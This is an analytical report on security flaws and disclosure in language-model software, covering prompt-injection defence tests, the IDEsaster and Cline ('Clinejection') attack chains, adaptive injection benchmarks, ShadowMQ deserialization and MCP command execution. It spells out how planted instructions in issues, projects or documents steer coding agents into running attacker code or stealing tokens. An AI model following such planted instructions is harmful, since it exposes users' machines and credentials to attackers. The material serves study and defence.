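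The SpellSmith system reads a tool's description and list of inputs and estimates which kinds of coding flaw the tool might have. It then adds a warning to the description about which inputs are risky and which requests the model should refuse. In a second step, it prompts the model to reconsider each call before the call goes to the server. SpellSmith does not change the server's code.

The researchers wrote 792 attack prompts based on real flaws in 45 MCP servers. They used the prompts to try to make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, send a vulnerable tool a dangerous value, such as a file path that leads outside the permitted folder.

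| Warning in the tool description | Successful attempts | Successful attempts when the model also reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the type SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Without a defence, about 506 of the 792 prompts worked at least once. With the identified warning and the second look, only one did.

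Shi and colleagues take the table as evidence that precise warnings help, but the wrong warning did nearly as well as the right one and much better than the general one. Any detailed warning may make the model more likely to treat requests as attacks. If so, the model may also refuse more legitimate requests, which the experiment did not measure. Asking the model to reconsider had the largest effect by itself, but it adds a step to each call.

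The test also leaves out attacks tailored to the defence, which gave the previous defences the most trouble. The prompts used ten known styles of disguise, but no attacker studied the new descriptions and adapted to them, although the paper's introduction says there will be adversarial tests. The attack text came in as the user's own request, so the results may not apply to instructions hidden in an email or web page. The results also don't show how other models would respond to the same warnings.

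Text-based defences are appealing partly because code fixes take work. In the researchers' sample, a fix changed 204 lines on average, and four of the 41 fixes they examined left the flaw exploitable. A warning is a reasonable stopgap because it is quicker to write, and an operator could add one without waiting for the server's maintainers. But the flaw remains in the server, where anyone who can reach the server through another model, or without one, could still exploit it.

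### When does prompt injection count as a vulnerability?

If no patch can stop a model from being misled, maintainers have to decide how to handle reports of prompt injection. OpenClaw's security policy has at least two versions. One lists "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope without qualification, while another excludes only attacks that don't also bypass a policy, a login check or a sandbox. According to OpenClaw's triage rules, maintainers typically close such reports without changing any code.

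Under the narrower exclusion, whether a report is in scope depends on what the agent does after reading the hostile text. If a web page causes the agent to send a private file with an email tool that the operator has enabled, OpenClaw has worked as designed and the report is out of scope. If the page causes the agent to change a protected setting, a guard has failed, as in CVE-2026-45001.

LangChain asks for demonstrated exploitability, which puts the emphasis on the effect. A report showing that a planted instruction could steal files through a permitted tool might therefore be valid under LangChain's wording but invalid under OpenClaw's. The rules differ partly because OpenClaw is a finished assistant whose operator chooses its permissions, while LangChain is a set of parts that other developers assemble.

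People also disagree about whether prompt injection should receive CVEs. Supporters argue that operators and their tools look for security problems in CVE records, and that having to publish a CVE gives a maintainer a reason to change a dangerous default. Scope rules also leave some of these attacks uncounted, and CVEs would help fill that gap.

One argument against assigning a CVE to an agent's general weakness to prompt injection is that the CVE could not list a fixed version. Nearly every agent, in every version, may follow instructions in a web page. An alert about this would never go away, and operators would learn to ignore it. The weakness may also be in a model that the project did not make and that the operator can replace.

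A CVE seems most useful when prompt injection causes something that the project's code could have blocked, because operators then have an update to install. The general risk that an agent will misuse its permitted tools fits better in the documentation, next to the settings that grant those permissions. One weakness of this division is that a project can make almost any attack "permitted" by giving its agent broad permissions by default.

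The IDEsaster disclosures of December 2025 include examples of such CVEs. Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months examining code editors and coding assistants with built-in agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported that he found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had received CVEs. The affected products included Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and the open-source tools Cline and Roo Code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, every product he tested was vulnerable.

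The attacks combined prompt injection with ordinary editor features that predate the agents. For example, an editor may automatically run a program named in its settings file, which is convenient when only the user edits that file. If an agent can edit it too, a hostile instruction in a downloaded project can make the agent add the attacker's program to the file, and the editor will run it. Neither the feature nor the agent's ability to write files is a mistake by itself.

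Marzouk told The Hacker News that he was most surprised to find attack chains that worked in every product he tested. Although the products shared the weakness, each developer had to decide which files an agent may change and which editor features should stop trusting those files, then release its own update. A patch to Cursor doesn't protect people who use Cline, and a new editor feature can make the same attack possible again.

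### Turning a published attack into a shared test

When the same attack works in many products, each project benefits from testing for it. Widely used open tools for this include Nvidia's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and promptfoo. They send stored or generated attacks to a model or application and score the replies, so a team can try a published attack without rebuilding it from the paper.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open research platform for testing prompt injection attacks against defences. A contributor writes the attack as a small module that takes a user's task and generates a hostile instruction to go with it. The platform inserts the instruction at the beginning, middle or end of a document and passes the document through a defence the tester has chosen. It then records whether the model carried out the hostile instruction and whether it still did the user's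 task. The second measurement is necessary because a defence that blocked every document would otherwise get a perfect score.

Shared tests make it easier to see that a defence works only in the conditions its developers chose. Geng and colleagues found that defences which did well on some tasks often did poorly on others. They also found a kind of attack that most defences are not built to detect. If the user asks a question about a document and the attacker wants a wrong answer, the attacker can write false information in the document, which may then contain no suspicious instruction.

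Testing against a published attack becomes less informative as developers tune their defences to it. PIArena therefore includes an adaptive attack, in which another model rewrites the hostile instruction after each failure. The new version is subtler if the defence detected the last one, or more forceful if the model didn't follow it. This attack got past many of the defences PIArena tested, and models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

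A tester also has to repeat the attack and estimate how often it works, because a language model may refuse an instruction in one run and follow it in the next. The regression tests that accompany code patches need only one run, since a check for a negative number, for example, gives the same result every time.

Suppose an attack fails in each of 100 independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 2.95% and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 2.95% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. An attacker who sent 1,000 such messages could still succeed about 30 times. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

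By the same rule, the reply check that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks would have an upper bound of 0.02% on its leak rate. But the automated attacker built new attempts from old ones, so many were probably alike and provided less information than independent attempts would have. The real bound is therefore higher by an unknown amount.

A model that resists most single attacks can still fail in most cases if the attacker keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others.

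Testing one kind of attack, however many times, doesn't show how the assistant would handle another kind. An assistant that resists a hundred malicious emails might still follow an instruction hidden in an image, or one that arrives in two parts. The results also apply only to the model tested, so an operator has to run the tests again after switching to another model or when the provider updates the current one.

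## Can maintainers keep up with the reports?

The most detailed data on how maintainers respond to reported flaws in language-model-based software come from MCP servers. Shi and colleagues followed 53 flaws in 45 open-source servers, using data up to February 2026. They took 35 from CVE records and found the other 18 by reading security issues in the repositories of 100 popular servers.

### Response times for MCP servers

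Fixed flaws took an average of 37.3 days to go from the earliest public report to the commit that fixed them. Flaws still unfixed when data collection ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

| Reaction | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed with high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Fixed with low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Answered but did not fix | 9 | 17.0% |
| Did not answer | 3 | 5.7% |

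Maintainers answered 50 of the 53 reports and fixed 41 of the flaws, although not all of the fixes worked. Shi and colleagues call this response slow and inadequate, which seems a little harsh.

Neither average is the time a finder should expect to wait for a fix. The 37.3-day average leaves out flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, which include the slowest cases. The 92.3-day average covers flaws that were still unfixed when data collection ended, and it counts each wait only up to that date. A flaw reported ten days before the end counts as ten days, even if the fix took another year.

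Including the unfixed flaws gives a rough correction to the average wait. Together, the 41 fixed and 12 unfixed flaws spent about 2,637 days in public without a fix (41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3), or about 64 days for each of the 41 fixes. That would be the average wait if a flaw were equally likely to be fixed on any day. The true average is probably longer, because a maintainer who has ignored a report for three months is less likely to act the next day than one who has just received it, and some of the 12 flaws may never be fixed.

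The study also measures the time to a fix from when the flaw becomes public. If a maintainer works on a private report for two months and then publishes the patch and the advisory on the same day, the fix counts as taking no time. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens after a flaw becomes public than of how maintainers handle private reports.

### Servers with one developer, or none

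Popular servers and those with CVE records probably have more attentive maintainers than most. In *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Padilla (2026) searched for MCP servers of any kind that strangers could reach over the internet. He ran four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, using eleven sources, including package registries and internet-wide scanning services, and confirmed 640 servers. He then sent test requests to 414 of them.

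Most of the weaknesses Padilla found concerned access. Of the 414 servers, 380 did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling who may connect, though some had another check, such as a fixed token. He filed advisories for 68 flaws he had verified by hand. One server, for example, put a user's search text straight into a database query. When he wrote the paper, 19 of the advisories were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo.

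Padilla published each advisory either when the maintainer acknowledged it or when the embargo ran out, so the 19 published advisories are not a count of the maintainers who responded. Most of the 19 probably followed a maintainer's response, because his work had taken only about ten weeks, less than one embargo. But other maintainers may also have answered and still be working on a patch.

Padilla has promised exact response rates but so far gives only impressions. Some developers patched their server within 24 hours, while others had not replied after weeks. Most were individuals, and many had no security policy or contact address. A few had abandoned their repositories, though the code was still running on public servers.

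Padilla opened a public issue when a repository offered no private reporting. A finder who describes the flaw in a public issue also tells attackers about it, but one who leaves out the details has to hope that the developer notices the message and replies. Coordinated disclosure works even less well for an abandoned project, because the deadline passes without a patch. Publication then helps only operators who read the advisory and shut the server down.

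Finders also have trouble telling whether a server is safe. Of the 464 servers that Padilla reached on 21 July, 193 did not respond on 24 July. Some may have been test copies the developer had deleted, and others may have been on laptops that were switched off. Deleting a copy or switching off a laptop doesn't fix the flaw, because the same code can come back at another address.

### The Cline case

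Projects backed by a company can miss reports too. A report about Cline, an open-source coding assistant whose company had recently celebrated five million installs, went unanswered for more than a month.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent that read each new issue on GitHub and replied to it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands, so an instruction in an issue's title could make it run a stranger's code. The agent did not have the tokens for publishing releases, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly job that publishes test versions. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal that job's tokens, which could also publish ordinary releases.

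The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. His account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan), and the company's, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), give the same main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline's developers add the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private form and by email |
| 8 January | Khan emails one of the developers |
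| 18 January | Khan sends a message to Cline's chief executive |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and the developers remove the agent within 30 minutes |
| 11 February | Cline's developers tell Khan that they have replaced all publishing tokens |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old token to publish an unauthorised release |
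| 24 February | Cline publishes its post-mortem |

Nobody at Cline acted on the report for 39 days, and neither account explains why. The removal then took half an hour. Padilla often found no security contact, but Khan could use Cline's private reporting form or its listed security address.

Khan published well before the customary 90 days were over, while the flaw was still open. This put Cline's users at risk, but there were already signs that someone else knew about the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs had failed in an unusual way that matched the traces of an attack tool Khan had released earlier. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, the attacker had come across Khan's public proof of concept before he announced it. If so, waiting a few more weeks to publish would have protected very few people.

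The rest of the repair went wrong. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working publishing tokens, and he passed it on. Cline's developers replied the next day that the old tokens no longer worked, but they had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the one at risk.

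At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The new version installed OpenClaw on the user's computer but was otherwise the same as the previous one. Cline's developers published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, and revoked the right token. The advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) appeared in the GitHub Advisory Database on 19 February.

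A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the release did not start its gateway (The Hacker News, 2026). However, the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware instead.

Cline's response would look excellent by Shi and colleagues' measure, because the developers removed the agent on the day the flaw became public. The measure would not count the 39 days before publication or the eight days in which a stolen token still worked. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and its developers now test whether revoked tokens still work. In late February they were still setting up a process with time limits for answering reports.

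### From invalid reports to valid ones

Padilla's developers and Cline's each had trouble with a single report, whereas the problem for maintainers of widely used open-source software in general is the number of reports they receive.

At first, many of those reports were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, ended the project's paid bug bounty in January 2026 because of the number of low-quality AI-written reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Lbath and colleagues say about 5% of the reports cURL received in 2025 were confirmed as real vulnerabilities. A maintainer may need hours to disprove a convincing report that a language model can write in minutes.

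The reports then got better. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Infosecurity Magazine that the change came in spring 2026, when AI companies gave selected users access to models much stronger at security work. By October, Stenberg was describing many high-quality reports, though mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. The maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed 97% of the reports in one count. The difference between 5% and 97% may be due as much to who sent the reports as to when they arrived.

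Better reports can mean more work, because a maintainer can close an invalid report after failing to reproduce the problem, but a valid one needs a patch, a review, a release and an advisory. The OpenSSL team, which maintains another encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox was receiving about 70 messages a month, including general enquiries, up from about nine. Across all software, organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

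Many of the valid reports are also duplicates. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. A duplicate needs no new patch, but somebody has to recognise it, which is difficult when two people describe the same flaw differently. The maintainers must then agree on a publication date with everyone who reported the flaw.

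Duplicate reports also weaken the argument for keeping flaws secret. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

These examples come from old projects that run on a huge number of machines. OpenClaw's maintainers faced a comparable flood of reports in early 2026. An MCP server with one developer may receive no reports until someone like Padilla scans it.

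### Which reports lead to fixes?

Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix in nine sets, grouped by how the reports reach the code's owners. The comparison covers software in general.

| Source of the reports | How they arrive | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service (within 90 days) | Part of the owner's own work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
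| Google Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel (within 90 days) | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
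| XBOW, an AI agent, through the bounty platform HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Owners fixed 58 to 94% of the curated reports, and outside maintainers fixed 5 to 26% of the bulk ones. Lbath and colleagues warn that the groups also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of the reports, so the table does not prove that finders should send fewer, better reports, though that may well be good advice.

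The age of the reports alone could explain much of the difference in fix rates. Project Zero's count dates from February 2022, when developers had already had up to three years to fix the oldest reports. Anthropic's reports are much newer. In June 2026, the Atlantic Council found 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on Anthropic's public dashboard. By early November, the two Anthropic rows add up to 5,087 reports and 629 fixes. If the dashboard counted in the same way both times, more than two-thirds of the reports were less than five months old, and maintainers may still fix many of them. Over the same period, the number of unfixed reports tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

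The programmes also differ in who receives their reports. A team that reports a few important flaws in large companies' products reaches people whose job is to fix them, while a programme that scans a thousand open-source projects will reach many volunteers and some projects that nobody maintains. OSS-Fuzz sent far more reports than any other programme in the table and still had a high fix rate, so a large volume of reports doesn't necessarily lead to a low fix rate. syzbot, also an automated fuzzer, had a fix rate of 26% from 2019 to 2023, so low fix rates for bulk reports are older than the current AI tools.

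The grouping is debatable, because Patch the Planet counts as bulk although its engineers review the findings first. The two Anthropic rows make a closer comparison, because the same company found the flaws, and the reports that a firm had reviewed did five times as well. But the reviewed reports may have been older or more serious. A fair test would randomly assign confirmed flaws from one batch to be reported in bulk or individually, then count the fixes after the same number of days.

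### A steady median and a growing backlog

Other figures from Lbath and colleagues seem to show that developers are keeping up. The figures come from a sample of 1,417 advisories from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes the dates. This programme set the 120-day deadline for the llama.cpp flaw mentioned earlier. For flaws that vendors had fixed, the yearly median wait for a release has ranged from 96 to 119 days since 2016. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so the rise could easily be a blip.

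Google's Chrome team has become slightly faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median fix took 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days.

Like the 37.3-day figure for MCP servers, the Zero Day Initiative's steady median counts only flaws that were fixed. A team that fixes ten flaws a month, each after 100 days, and ignores all other reports would have a median of 100 days whether it received 20 reports a month or 200. The median can therefore stay steady while unfixed reports pile up.

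The sample has other limits as a guide to language-model-based software. None of its advisories credits an AI system, and the programme mostly deals with vendors, who can assign paid staff to a deadline. The sample's median also can't be compared with the MCP average to show that small projects respond faster, because one is measured from a private report and the other from a public one.

### Proof and patches with each report

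Some projects now require reporters to prove the flaws they report. Google's bounty programme for open-source software and GitHub's bounty programme adopted such rules in 2026, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of their effect. Among language-model tools, llama.cpp requires a working proof of concept, and LangChain has a similar rule for prompt injection.

Requiring proof should help most against the kind of reports that ended cURL's bounty, because it is hard to write a script that triggers a flaw that does not exist. It does little about duplicates, which can all come with valid proof. It also makes more work for honest finders, and a proof that relies on prompt injection may not work every time. A proof of concept is also dangerous if it leaks, as Khan's seems to have done.

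Lbath and colleagues also recommend that finders who use AI systems send a proposed fix with each report. They label this as their own deduction, and nobody has tested it. Patch the Planet provides some indirect evidence. Maintainers had merged 472 of its 679 patches, while only 506 of its 2,118 reports had led to a fix. If most of the merged patches fixed a reported flaw, the programme had supplied the code for nearly all of the fixes.

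The numbers are consistent with patches getting flaws fixed, but they would also look this way if the engineers wrote patches mainly for maintainers who had already answered and wanted help. Maintainers must also review any patch they receive, and AI-written patches often look plausible but are incomplete. A patch would not help the abandoned MCP servers in Padilla's scan, because nobody is there to merge it.

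### Money for maintainers

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to help maintainers handle the reports. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. The Atlantic Council calls the grants "a genuine start" and argues that disclosure programmes will probably fail if they ignore whether projects can respond.

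The grants are small relative to the work. Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 281 projects by June. Split equally among those projects, the grants would come to about $44,000 each, less than an experienced developer's annual salary in many countries. The Atlantic Council gives no figures for what the grants have achieved. It suggests that researchers could start studying whether funding improves projects' security practices by using Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool that rates those practices.

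Alpha-Omega has already supported language-model tools through the audit of 25 AI projects described earlier. The Atlantic Council names the donors of the new grants but not the recipients, so it is less clear whether these grants reach such projects.

Money would help a volunteer who wants to fix flaws but lacks the time. It is less clear that money would have helped in the Cline case, where a company had the staff to remove the flaw in half an hour but failed to act on the report.

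### The coalitions of 2026

Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five joint projects announced by companies and foundations between May and July 2026. In July, the US government added a programme called Gold Eagle, with plans for a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell has the most funding, with a stated $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. In its premium service, a customer reports a flaw in a particular version of a package. Red Hat's engineers confirm the flaw, write a patch for that version, coordinate with the original project and deliver a signed copy of the corrected program. This spares maintainers much of the work, but the service starts with the packages that paying customers use.

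Athena, led by the security company Chainguard, pools the flaws that its members find with AI models. Chainguard patches them privately and gives members the corrected versions before disclosure, while everyone else waits for the public fix. In early July, Chainguard's chief executive said that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them critical or high in severity. "Processed" is vague, and the figure does not show how many flaws the projects themselves have fixed.

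The Linux Foundation's Akrites comes closer to providing what small projects lack. The foundation announced it at the end of June, with plans for a shared security incident response team and a standard disclosure process. Akrites is meant to collect findings from other programmes, including Red Hat's and Chainguard's, and bring them to the maintainers. If that works, one team could recognise duplicates before they reach volunteers. The other two projects are Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance and OSERA, an alliance for the financial sector.

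Lightwell and Athena grew out of the needs of large companies, particularly banks, and neither is specifically for language-model-based software. An inference server such as vLLM could qualify if enough of those companies use it. Akrites covers open-source packages and libraries more broadly, which could in principle include agent frameworks and MCP servers. A server that one person wrote in a weekend and left running is unlikely to be a high priority for anyone, although a shared team with permission to publish a patched copy might be the only way to get it fixed.

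## How does a fix reach copied code and dependent packages?

A team that patched an abandoned MCP server would still have to find out where else the flaw exists. Projects can share a flaw because they install the same package, because one copied code from another, or because they rely on the same risky design.

| What the projects share | Who must act | Can tools find the affected projects? |
|---|---|---|
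| A dependency | The package's maintainers release a fix, and each downstream project moves to the fixed version | Usually, if the flaw has an advisory and the project lists the package |
| Copied code | Everyone who maintains a copy | Not by checking lists of packages, though a search of the code itself may work |
| A design | The designers, or else every project that uses the design | Tools can find who uses it, but not easily who uses it unsafely |

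### ShadowMQ: the same mistake in six projects

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security examined Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. Parts of Llama Stack exchanged messages over a network using a library called ZeroMQ. The Python version of ZeroMQ has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and rebuilds a Python object from it with pickle, a format that can run code when loaded. Llama Stack used this function on a connection that required no login, so anyone who could reach the connection could send a message that ran their own code. This type of flaw is called unsafe deserialization.

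Meta patched the flaw in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format for plain data. Oligo's researchers then looked at other inference servers and found nearly identical code in five of them. They called the pattern ShadowMQ.

The best evidence of copying is the comment "Adapted from vLLM" at the top of SGLang's vulnerable file. Oligo's researchers also traced the code in Modular's Max Server to both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News describes Meta's flaw as the root cause, but neither it nor Oligo identifies a file copied from Meta. The developers of vLLM or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM may have made the same mistake independently, because it is easy to use the function without noticing the danger.

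By November 2025, the six projects had responded in quite different ways.

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
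| SGLang | None listed | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Had not patched it |

Oligo's researchers count the vLLM flaw as fixed, while The Hacker News says the developers addressed it without fixing it. The second description is more accurate for anyone who still runs the old engine. The flaw appears to be the one mentioned earlier that the maintainers decided not to patch.

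Nvidia's fix also differs from Meta's. TensorRT-LLM now rejects messages that lack the right authentication code, which the sender computes from a secret key. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but it does not make pickle itself safe. If the program still uses pickle after the check, an attacker who steals the key could run code as before.

Meta fixed the flaw seven months before vLLM and TensorRT-LLM did. During that time, an operator who checked vLLM against a list of known flaws would not have found this one, because the advisory named only Meta's software. The problem is worse for SGLang and Sarathi-Serve, which have no CVE record of the flaw for a scanner to match.

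Searching the code for `recv_pyobj()` would have worked much better. A scanner could flag every call with one short rule, whether a developer had copied the code or written it independently. The search would miss programs that receive the message and call pickle in separate steps. Attackers can run the same search, and since October 2024 they have been able to learn what to look for from Meta's patch.

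Oligo's researchers also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the researchers identified only some of these connections as belonging to inference servers, so the total is not a count of vulnerable inference servers.

### The dispute over MCP's local connections

MCP's stdio transport lets an application start an MCP server on the same computer and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, the channels programs normally use to read and write text. The application's settings contain the command that starts the server. Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to their programs, run that command.

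This is harmless when the computer's owner writes the settings, but some web applications let visitors write them. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the security company OX Security found this problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. In the setting for the command that starts an MCP server, a visitor could enter any command, and the machine running GPT Researcher would run it. If the command did not start an MCP server, the software reported an error only after running it.

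OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* attributes the flaw to MCP's design. Its researchers found the same behaviour in the SDK for every programming language they examined, and argued that developers who build on these SDKs inherit the danger without warning. They proposed that developers either list the permitted commands in advance or turn on a setting whose name makes clear that it is unsafe. They say Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

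OX Security reports that Anthropic considers the current behaviour a secure default and thinks developers are responsible for checking what users enter. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this is OX Security's description, and that the only word Anthropic has put on the record is "expected". Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

The security policy of the Model Context Protocol project comes closest to a full defence. It says that the application starts the server as a local program, and that both may have the same privileges. The SDK therefore does not protect either from the other, because a malicious server can already run code once it is started. This is reasonable for an application and its server, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a third person, such as a website visitor, chooses the command that starts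 the server.

Anthropic may also no longer be the only party to persuade, because it donated MCP to a body within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

OX Security's figures suggest a larger problem than its evidence supports. It counts more than 150 million downloads and estimates up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. But one developer can download a package many times, and an MCP program is exposed in this way only if someone other than its owner can influence the command. The company also sells a product that detects this pattern. Its stronger evidence is that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms.

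Downstream projects responded unevenly. Of the ten products in OX Security's list of CVEs, three had patches (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), one had a warning, and the other six were marked only as "reported". LangFlow, a tool for building agents, is not on that list. OX Security reported the problem to LangFlow's maintainers on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March, 66 days later.

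LangChain's MCP adapter and FastMCP, another library for building MCP software, both passed the command to Anthropic's SDK unchanged, so developers who use either one have to add any checks themselves. The developers of Flowise, another agent-building tool, knew about the risk and allowed only certain programs, but OX Security's researchers got past the check in one step because a permitted program had an option for running other commands. OpenClaw's command approval system failed in much the same way.

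The Flowise case weakens both positions. It suggests that if each project writes its own checks, many will be faulty, even when the developers know the danger. But a list of permitted programs in the SDK could fail for the same reason, since many MCP servers start through general-purpose programs that can run almost anything. OX Security is too optimistic when it says that a change to the protocol would instantly protect every downstream project. Each project would still have to adopt the new SDK, and some developers would turn on the unsafe setting to keep their programs working.

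The setting would still be useful because it would show developers and reviewers where a program can run arbitrary commands. At present, a scanner can find every program that uses the stdio transport, but it must then trace whether a stranger can choose the command, which is much harder than searching for a function name.

CVE records also describe flaws in a shared design poorly, because each record normally names a product and its affected versions. OX Security lists CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw in LiteLLM, but llmist's *MCP Security* describes it as a flaw in all four official SDKs. That page is the documentation of a small project that added its own list of permitted commands. An operator who relied on OX Security's list would check LiteLLM, while a reader of llmist's page would check every program that uses MCP.

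### Vulnerable dependencies in 52 model projects

Dependencies should be the easiest of the three routes to handle, because a project usually lists the packages it needs. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the public code of 52 open language models, such as StarCoder, ChatGLM and Qwen. These projects hold the code released with a model, so they may not be typical of agent frameworks or chat interfaces.

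Of the 52 projects, 33 had a file listing the packages and versions they needed. In 25 of those files (75.8%), at least one entry allowed a version with a known flaw. StarCoder's file, for example, required version 4.28.1 of the transformers library, which had a known flaw.

The 75.8% probably overstates how many users received a vulnerable package. Some files require one exact version, and about 20% of those entries named a vulnerable version. Others accept a range, such as any version from 4.0 onwards, and the researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it included any affected version. A new installation normally gets the newest version in the range, which may be safe. The researchers also did not check whether each project used the faulty part of the package.

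To see how maintainers dealt with these flaws, Liu and colleagues searched for merged pull requests about security and confirmed 100 that fixed a real vulnerability. Of these, 79 updated a dependency, and 80 consisted of one addition and one deletion. But all 100 came from just nine projects, and more popular projects tended to have more of them.

The median update came 11 days after the package's maintainers released a safe version. Updates became rare after about 100 days, and the slowest took 502 days. Like the average fix time for MCP servers, these figures include only the updates that happened. The other 43 projects had no security-related pull requests in the data.

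In the study, the median time between the release of the first package version with a flaw and the public disclosure of that flaw was 56.2 months. For most of that period, the maintainers of a language-model project had no advisory to act on, and many of the projects did not exist for all of it. The figure therefore doesn't show how long maintainers took to update.

The figure also reflects a few big packages more than language-model software. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the 890 flaws in the data. TensorFlow is a general machine-learning library, Django is for building websites, and Ansible is for managing servers. Liu and colleagues compare their figure with the 39 months found in an earlier study of Python packages, and suggest that packages used by language models receive less scrutiny. But TensorFlow is one of the most closely examined packages in the set. A later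 study also has more time to pick up flaws that had been hidden for years, which would raise its median.

### How an advisory reaches a scanner

A Dependabot alert starts with a public record of the flaw. Maintainers can publish an advisory in their own repository, or the flaw may first appear in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. GitHub's staff then confirm that the record is valid and match it to a package and its affected versions, and Dependabot uses these reviewed records.

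*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 288,604 records from open-source and other software up to August 2025. GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of them, or 8.2%. Many of the rest concern software outside the package systems that GitHub covers, so the figure doesn't mean that Dependabot misses 92% of flaws in open-source packages.

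How soon GitHub reviews a flaw after a patch is released depends on where the flaw was first published. For records published after June 2022, when GitHub finished importing older entries from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the median time from patch release to review was two days if the maintainers had published their own advisory and 28 days if the flaw had first appeared in the NVD. Most of the difference arises before the review, because maintainers tend to publish their advisory with the patch, while a fixed flaw can take weeks to reach the NVD.

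Segal and colleagues built a simple model of the wait, in which every record joins one queue for review and those that go through the NVD first have an extra delay. The mean time from patch to review is

*T* = 1/(*m* − *a*) + *p* × *d*

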